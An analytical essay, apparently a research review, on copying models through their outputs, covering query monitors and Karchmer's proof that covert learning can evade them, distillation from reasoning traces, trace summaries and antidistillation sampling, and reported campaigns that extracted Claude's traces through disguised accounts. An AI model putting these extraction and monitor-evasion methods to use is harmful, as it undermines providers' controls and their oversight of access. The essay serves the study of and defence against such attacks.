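The formula also gives the same number for a cutoff as for a network with a billion parameters. *OML* (2024), a proposal for distributing models while their owners keep control, sets a cap that does depend on the model's complexity $d$. It requires the number of answers to random queries to stay below a constant times $(d + \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$. Staying below this cap is necessary but not sufficient to prevent copying, since an attacker who chooses queries or starts from a pretrained network may need far fewer answers.

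### Defences that watch the queries

An owner can look for suspicious queries instead of altering the model's answers. Detection alone doesn't protect a model, as Oliynyk and colleagues point out in their survey, so the owner still has to act on it, for example by closing an account. In *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, Karchmer asks what such monitoring can guarantee. A monitor is complete if benign customers can use the model freely, and sound if it catches attackers and prevents them from copying the model.

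Monitoring could help protect models that are hard to learn from ordinary inputs but easy to learn from chosen ones. It can't help if ordinary inputs are enough to copy the model, as with a linear classifier, because an attacker can send only those. It isn't needed if even chosen inputs aren't enough, as with a pseudorandom function.

For such models, Karchmer shows that a complete and sound monitor can give provable security. If no efficient method can learn the model from random examples, and the monitor confines every customer to queries like those examples, then no efficient attacker can copy it. One example is Kearns and Valiant's RSA decryption function, whose normal inputs are a number followed by its successive squares. The chosen queries that reveal its secret exponent, such as 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, don't have this form, so a monitor can easily reject them.

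Karchmer's other result is negative and concerns models that a small (polynomial-size) decision tree can compute. Under a cryptographic assumption, no efficient monitor for these models can be both sound and complete, even if completeness is required only in a basic sense.

The proof builds on *Covert Learning*, in which Canetti and Karchmer (2021) imagine a biologist running experiments in a laboratory where anyone can watch. With every earlier method they knew of for learning from chosen queries, an onlooker could learn the function too. Their own methods reveal no more to an efficient onlooker than random examples would. If the onlooker is a model owner's monitor, it can't distinguish the attacker from a customer who sends random inputs, so it has to serve both or block both.

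The same attack gets past every efficient monitor of this kind, so here the attacker doesn't even need to choose last.

The assumption is that learning parity with noise is hard, that is, no efficient method can find the secret set of positions that defines a parity function from random $n$-bit strings when some of their labels are wrong. If every label were correct, linear equations would reveal the set, but solving them means adding equations together, which compounds the errors. If 10 percent of labels are wrong, the sum of 10 labels is right only about 55 percent of the time, and the sum of 20 only about 51 percent.

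Karchmer needs the problem to be subexponentially hard, which nobody has proved. This means that, for some constant $c$ between 0 and 1, no algorithm can solve it in $2^{n^c}$ steps. If $c$ is one half and $n$ is 10,000, that is $2^{100}$ steps.

The theorem covers a narrow range of models. It doesn't apply to an image classifier unless a small decision tree could do the same job, and nobody has shown that for the networks people train. The theorem also depends on the distribution of inputs. Karchmer extends the attack to other distributions, but only if the features are independent and the model depends on very few of them, perhaps ten out of 1,000. The words in real emails aren't independent, since "prize" and "winner" often appear together. A monitor might therefore notice an attacker whose made-up emails lack such patterns.

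The theorem also leaves open defences that don't depend on recognising suspicious queries, such as raising the price, limiting how many queries anyone can send, or checking customers' identities.

### How realistic worst-case attackers are

Perhaps few attackers resemble the ones in these tests. Tang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the served model's design, can reproduce the defence exactly, and has unlimited queries and ample computing power. Chen, Zhu and colleagues note that recovering the original answers means training many extra networks, which takes considerable computing power. A thief who would save only $405 by copying a CIFAR-10 classifier might not find that worthwhile.

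But some adaptations take almost no effort. An attacker who discards the probabilities doesn't need to know anything about QUEEN or train any extra networks, and that alone raised the CIFAR-10 copy from 10 to 81.2 percent. Ullah and Khojasteh's 2026 defence had the same weakness. The more elaborate attacks take a lot of work to develop but are easy to repeat, because one person can write the program and share it with others.

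Cryptographers have assumed since the nineteenth century that the enemy knows everything about the system except the key. The same standard makes sense for a published defence, since anyone can read the paper and test attacks on their own version of the server. Few defences against copying meet this standard. *Meta concerns in MLSecPriv May2025* (2025), a set of lecture slides, concludes that current ways of preventing or detecting extraction "are not effective".

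A defence that stops only unprepared attackers can still be worth having, especially if the attackers who succeed don't share their copies. Suppose 100 people try to copy a model, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of adapting successfully. If those who succeed keep their copies private, about 95 people end up without one. But there is a 99.4 percent chance that at least one person succeeds, and if that person publishes the copy, the other 99 can have it too.

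## How much of a language model passes to a copy trained on its outputs?

A language model's text gives a copier much more to learn from than an image classifier's labels. A label that names one of ten classes carries at most 3.3 bits of information, so 45,000 labels carry at most about 150,000 bits. If a language model's answer has 1,000 tokens, and each token gives the copier one bit that it couldn't have predicted, then 150 answers carry as much information as all those labels.

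Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Researchers call the model that writes the text the teacher and the model that learns from it the student, which in an attack is the copy. The student sees a question $q$ and the teacher's answer, a series of tokens $x_1,\dots,x_n$, and adjusts its parameters to reduce

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln p(x_t \mid q, x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's next token, given the earlier ones. Each token is a separate training example, so one long answer can give the student thousands of examples.

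Many current models also write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer. Suppose three pens cost $2 and someone asks the price of 12. The answer "$8" gives a student model one result to imitate, while a trace that divides 12 by 3 and then multiplies 4 by 2 shows a method that also works for other quantities. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, calls traces a prime target for this kind of copying.

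In an extreme case, a server that computed a pseudorandom function and showed its trace would disclose the secret key, and so the whole function, in one answer. Most customers can do without the trace, so hiding it might hurt copiers much more than honest users. Defences that alter a classifier's answers have mostly failed to hurt copiers more.

### What students learn from their teachers

Early copies of chatbots sounded like the originals but had little of their ability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained openly available models on text from ChatGPT. Human raters scored the copies' answers highly because the copies had picked up ChatGPT's confident, fluent style. But on tests of factual knowledge and coding, the copies closed little or none of the gap to ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training text covered heavily.

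Later students learned from reasoning traces, and their developers kept training them after distillation. The next step is usually reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems with checkable answers and training makes its successful attempts more likely. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, compared distillation with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone in almost every case. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat both, although they had the resources to test that combination only on models with up to three billion parameters.

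Distillation can prepare a student for reinforcement learning, which needs some successes to build on. Suppose a student solves a type of problem once in 10,000 attempts. In 64 attempts, it has a 0.6 percent chance of producing at least one correct solution that training can reinforce. If the teacher's traces raise its success rate to 1 percent, that chance becomes 47 percent. A test given straight after distillation would show almost no improvement, but the student could now improve quickly through reinforcement learning.

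What a student learns also depends on the questions the teacher answers. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, trained American models on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model, to improve their financial reasoning. The teacher's censorship score was 45 points higher on questions sensitive in China than on matched control questions. The students got better at financial reasoning, but their censorship stayed at its original level. A teacher's safeguards could fail to pass to a student in the same way, as model owners fear.

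Yu and colleagues, whose company sells models for finance, also found that a model trained on its own outputs scored as well as one trained on the outputs of the more advanced Chinese model. So some of a student's improvement after distillation may come from training on the right kind of problem rather than from ability taken from the teacher.

### Complete traces and summaries

Several companies now show users a summary of the trace instead of the full trace. Anthropic tested how much this hinders students. According to 许's Chinese news report *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a student trained on complete traces from Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4 percent of the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which come from real software projects. A student trained on summarised traces solved 71.8 percent, failing 141 tasks instead of 98.

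How much of the teacher's help survived the summarising depends on what the student could do before distillation. If both students started from a model that scored $b$ percent, the summaries preserved this share of the gain:

$$\frac{71.8-b}{80.4-b}.$$

The table works this out for three possible starting scores.

| Score before distillation | Gain from complete traces | Gain from summaries | Share of the gain that summaries preserve |
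|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40.4 points | 31.8 points | 79% |
| 60% | 20.4 points | 11.8 points | 58% |
| 70% | 10.4 points | 1.8 points | 17% |

Hiding the trace took away only about a fifth of the benefit if the student started at 40 percent, but most of it if the student started at 70. The two reported scores fit either case, so they show that complete traces are better training data but not how much ability the student gained from the summaries.

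OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that the benchmark has flawed tests and that its tasks have leaked into training data. If both students started from the same model, leaked solutions probably raised both scores, so the gap of 8.6 points is more informative than either score alone.

OpenAI has reported a gap in the same direction in an experiment on coding and defensive security tasks, summarised in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026). Student models trained on exact reasoning traces did better than those trained on high-level summaries, even after light reinforcement learning.

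Javaheri and colleagues got a different result in mathematics. They trained one copy of a three-billion-parameter Llama model on complete traces from a larger open model, and another copy on material reconstructed from summaries. The second copy was worse immediately after distillation. After reinforcement learning, the two performed almost equally on the harder problems, and both beat a model trained only with reinforcement learning. Models trained using summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini also did about as well as models trained on complete traces from the same sources.

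That comparison leaves out the easiest set of problems, where students trained from summaries sometimes lost more of their earlier knowledge. It also covers only small students and only mathematics, where a program can easily check an answer. A programming task may take dozens of steps, and a summary could omit details that matter at each one. On the other hand, OpenAI did only a little reinforcement learning, and a longer run might have closed its gap too.

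Javaheri and colleagues criticise earlier tests, including one in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, for measuring students before any reinforcement learning. The criticism is sound, since a serious rival would keep training. But reinforcement learning uses a lot of computing power. If a student trained on summaries needs more reinforcement learning to catch up, hiding the trace makes the copy more expensive to produce, even if the finished copy is just as good.

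### Text that makes poor training data

An owner can also show the trace but alter it so that students learn badly from it. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) does this by changing the teacher's probabilities of picking each token.

As in Ullah and Khojasteh's defence for image classifiers, which is an adaptation of this method, a small model stands in for the attacker's student. Let $\theta$ be its parameters and $\ell(\theta)$ its error on the abilities the owner wants to protect. Training on a token $x$ moves the parameters a small step $\eta$ in the direction that makes $x$ more probable, which changes the error by about

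$$\eta\,\nabla \ell(\theta)\cdot\nabla \ln p_\theta(x).$$

The owner wants the teacher to favour tokens for which this number is large, because they make a student worse. Calculating it separately for tens of thousands of possible tokens would be slow, but the product has a second meaning. It is also proportional to how fast $\ln p_\theta(x)$ rises when the parameters move in the direction that increases the error. So the owner makes one deliberately worsened version of the stand-in, $\theta' = \theta + \varepsilon\nabla\ell(\theta)$, and compares the two:

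$$\Delta(x) = \frac{\ln p_{\theta'}(x) - \ln p_\theta(x)}{\varepsilon}.$$

A token is harmful to learn from if the worsened version gives it a higher probability than the original does. In the simplest form of the method, the teacher picks each token with probability proportional to $p_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,e^{\lambda\Delta(x)}$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence.

Suppose the teacher would write "so" 60 percent of the time and "then" 40 percent. The stand-in gives each word 50 percent, and its worsened version gives them 45 and 55 percent. With $\lambda/\varepsilon = 5$, the owner multiplies 60 by $0.9^5$ and 40 by $1.1^5$, then rescales them to add up to 100. The teacher now writes "so" about 35 percent of the time and "then" about 65 percent. A reader would hardly notice the change, but a long trace contains many such choices, and all of them make a student trained on it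 worse.

Savani and colleagues compared the method with temperature sampling, a standard way of adjusting how randomly a model chooses tokens, on two collections of mathematics problems. At the same level of teacher accuracy, students trained on the altered traces did significantly worse than students trained on traces from temperature sampling. The defence therefore works better than just adding randomness, but the teacher may still lose accuracy as the defence gets stronger.

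Javaheri and colleagues measured that drawback and tested students that continued to learn. The teacher had 1.5 billion parameters and the students had 0.5 billion. The table compares students trained on altered traces with one trained on unaltered traces.

| Strength of the defence | Relative fall in the teacher's performance | Student after distillation | Student after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
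| Low | 10% | Worse | Almost the same |
| Mild | 30% | Worse | Almost the same |
| High | 86% | Worse | Still worse |

After a 10 percent relative fall, a teacher that solved 60 percent of problems would solve 54 percent. Javaheri and colleagues think even that would probably be too much for a commercial service. At the low and mild settings, a student trained on the altered traces still ended up better than one that had reinforcement learning without distillation. Further training eliminated the attacker's loss at these settings, but honest users were permanently left with a weaker teacher. At the high setting the student's loss lasted, but the teacher was so poor that nobody would want to copy or use it.

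These models are much smaller than commercial ones, and a larger teacher might have more harmless ways to vary its wording. Still, several defences for image classifiers failed against adaptive attackers in much the same way.

Later methods have added other aims. An attacker who can recognise altered traces can throw them away, so Hartman, Javaraman and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, account for the risk of detection when altering them. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, rewrite traces both to make them worse training data and to leave a watermark, a pattern the owner can look for in a suspected student. A watermark can provide evidence of copying but doesn't prevent it, and Javaheri and colleagues warn that subtle patterns in text tend to be fragile.

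### How much copying takes place

Most reports of large-scale copying come from the companies that own the models and from the US government. In February 2026, Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek, all Chinese laboratories. The laboratories mainly targeted Claude's reasoning, coding and use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

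OpenAI made a similar complaint that month. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) describes a memo to US lawmakers in which the company accused DeepSeek of using distillation to "free-ride" on American models. In October, Anthropic added that Zhipu, another Chinese developer, had distilled the cybersecurity abilities of leading US models.

On 8 September 2026, three US agencies issued a joint advisory naming six Chinese companies that together obtained billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the advisory calls distillation the "critical core" of how these companies develop models. The agencies say that distillation itself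 is a legitimate technique, but object to the use of disguised accounts and other ways around the providers' controls.

The text is cheap at these volumes. If each of the 16 million exchanges with Claude contained 1,000 tokens of output at $20 per million tokens, the total would be $320,000, compared with about $62 million for the chip time used to train Llama 3 405B. The buyer would still need a capable model to train and the computing power for reinforcement learning.

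Counts of exchanges and tokens don't measure how much the students learned. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that China locks in gains with each generation of American models its developers distil. In his newsletter Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert asks how much distillation really contributes to Chinese models. According to Javaheri and colleagues, DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its R1 model and a news report in *Nature* rebutted the first accusations against the company, but similar accusations have resurfaced.

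Anthropic also has an interest in these claims, since it competes with the companies it accuses and cites their campaigns as a reason to restrict exports of advanced chips. It gives fairly detailed evidence that the collection took place, including payment patterns, network addresses and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. The evidence that distillation explains the rivals' progress is much weaker. Showing that would require comparing their models with versions trained without the collected text, which only the rivals could do.

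### What the new defences achieve and cost

By October 2026, Anthropic was restricting access to Claude's traces, using automatic classifiers to block attempts to extract them, and imposing tighter limits on accounts that kept trying. 许 reports that the company has also closed tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack. OpenAI has similar protections. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

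Anthropic estimates that the number of reasoning tokens distillers extract is now "10 to 100 times lower", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). Anthropic calls the evidence early, and the company can count only the extraction it detects.

The safeguards burden some honest customers. The classifiers wrongly block fewer than 0.1 percent of legitimate requests, but legitimate requests are far more common than attacks. If one request in 1,000 is an extraction attempt and the classifiers catch 90 percent of these, then out of a million requests they would block 900 attacks and up to 999 legitimate requests, so about half of the blocked requests could be innocent. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for blocked requests, provided the safeguard's false-positive rate is below 0.1 percent. Some developers have also had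 to update their software to work with the restrictions.

许 adds that Anthropic gave up "meaningful" revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of distillers' traffic. At an average of $5 per million tokens, each trillion would have brought in $5 million. Distillers are paying customers, so a provider that does nothing about them earns more in the short run.

Less data probably means a weaker copy, but a student trained on 99 percent less data needn't learn 99 percent less. For one of the image classifiers described earlier, cutting the number of queries by 98 percent lowered the copy's fidelity only from 95.4 to 82.7 percent. Language-model students could show a similar pattern, because they learn common methods from the first few thousand traces, and later traces mostly repeat those methods. The Frontier Model Forum says that a student's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the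 attacker obtains and partly on computing power, and a rival with enough computing power can make up for some missing data through reinforcement learning.

As a rough comparison, a 99 percent cut would reduce 16 million exchanges to 160,000, slightly more than the whole campaign that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek. If a campaign of that size was a serious threat, a 99 percent cut would still allow a serious threat. If it was too small to matter much, the cut looks far more effective, but the accusation against DeepSeek looks less important. The answer depends on how a student model's ability changes with the number of traces it is trained on, which a count of harvested tokens doesn't measure.

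Attackers still have the traces they collected earlier, though MiniMax's rapid switch to the new Claude suggests that these lose value as better models appear. Attackers who can't learn from Claude can also switch to another provider's less protected model and may learn nearly as much, so Anthropic has urged other companies to adopt similar defences.

### What users still need to see

Some honest users need the reasoning trace. O'Shei argues that customers pay for its tokens and rely on it to notice when an autonomous system has stopped following instructions, perhaps before the system deletes something important. Researchers use traces too. Interconnects reports that prominent early research on reasoning built on Gemini's visible traces, and that Google probably hid them because it feared distillation.

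Summaries are a compromise, and much of what makes them useful to users also makes them useful to copiers. If a customer can learn from a summary why an agent deleted a file, a student model trained on it can learn something about how the agent decides what to do. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a researcher who asks for a proof. Leaving out steps would make the proof less useful for training a model, but also less useful to the researcher, because the steps are what the researcher asked for.

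Unlike the answers of a pseudorandom function, a finished computer program shows how to solve the problem, even if the customer never sees the false starts. The student can also run the program's tests on its own attempts and learn from the attempts that pass. The hidden trace would speed up this learning, but the student can often find a workable method without it once it can recognize a good solution.

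A rival can also benefit without imitating any text. In the campaign that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, some requests were for Claude to grade answers against a set of criteria. The grades could then guide another model's reinforcement learning, even though a grade is little more than a class label. Hiding Claude's reasoning doesn't make the grades less accurate, and customers who use Claude to mark essays or check translations need accurate grades.

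Owners can go further by refusing to answer some questions. Javaheri and colleagues describe safeguards that stop Claude Fable 5 from answering cybersecurity questions, which reportedly defeated a rival's attempt to distil its abilities in that field. Refusing protects the ability much better than hiding the trace, but it also withholds the ability from honest customers. They consider this sensible for cybersecurity, where the danger is unusually high. An owner could hardly do the same for ordinary programming, because many customers are paying for it.

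Hiding the trace therefore slows the transfer of ability to a copy, but a useful model still passes some on. The student trained on summaries of Claude's traces solved 359 of the 500 programming tasks, although it had some of that ability before training. Slower transfer may be enough for an owner whose models improve quickly. If hiding traces delays a rival by six months and the owner releases a better model every three, the owner can release two better models during the delay. If progress slows, the rival has time to catch up.
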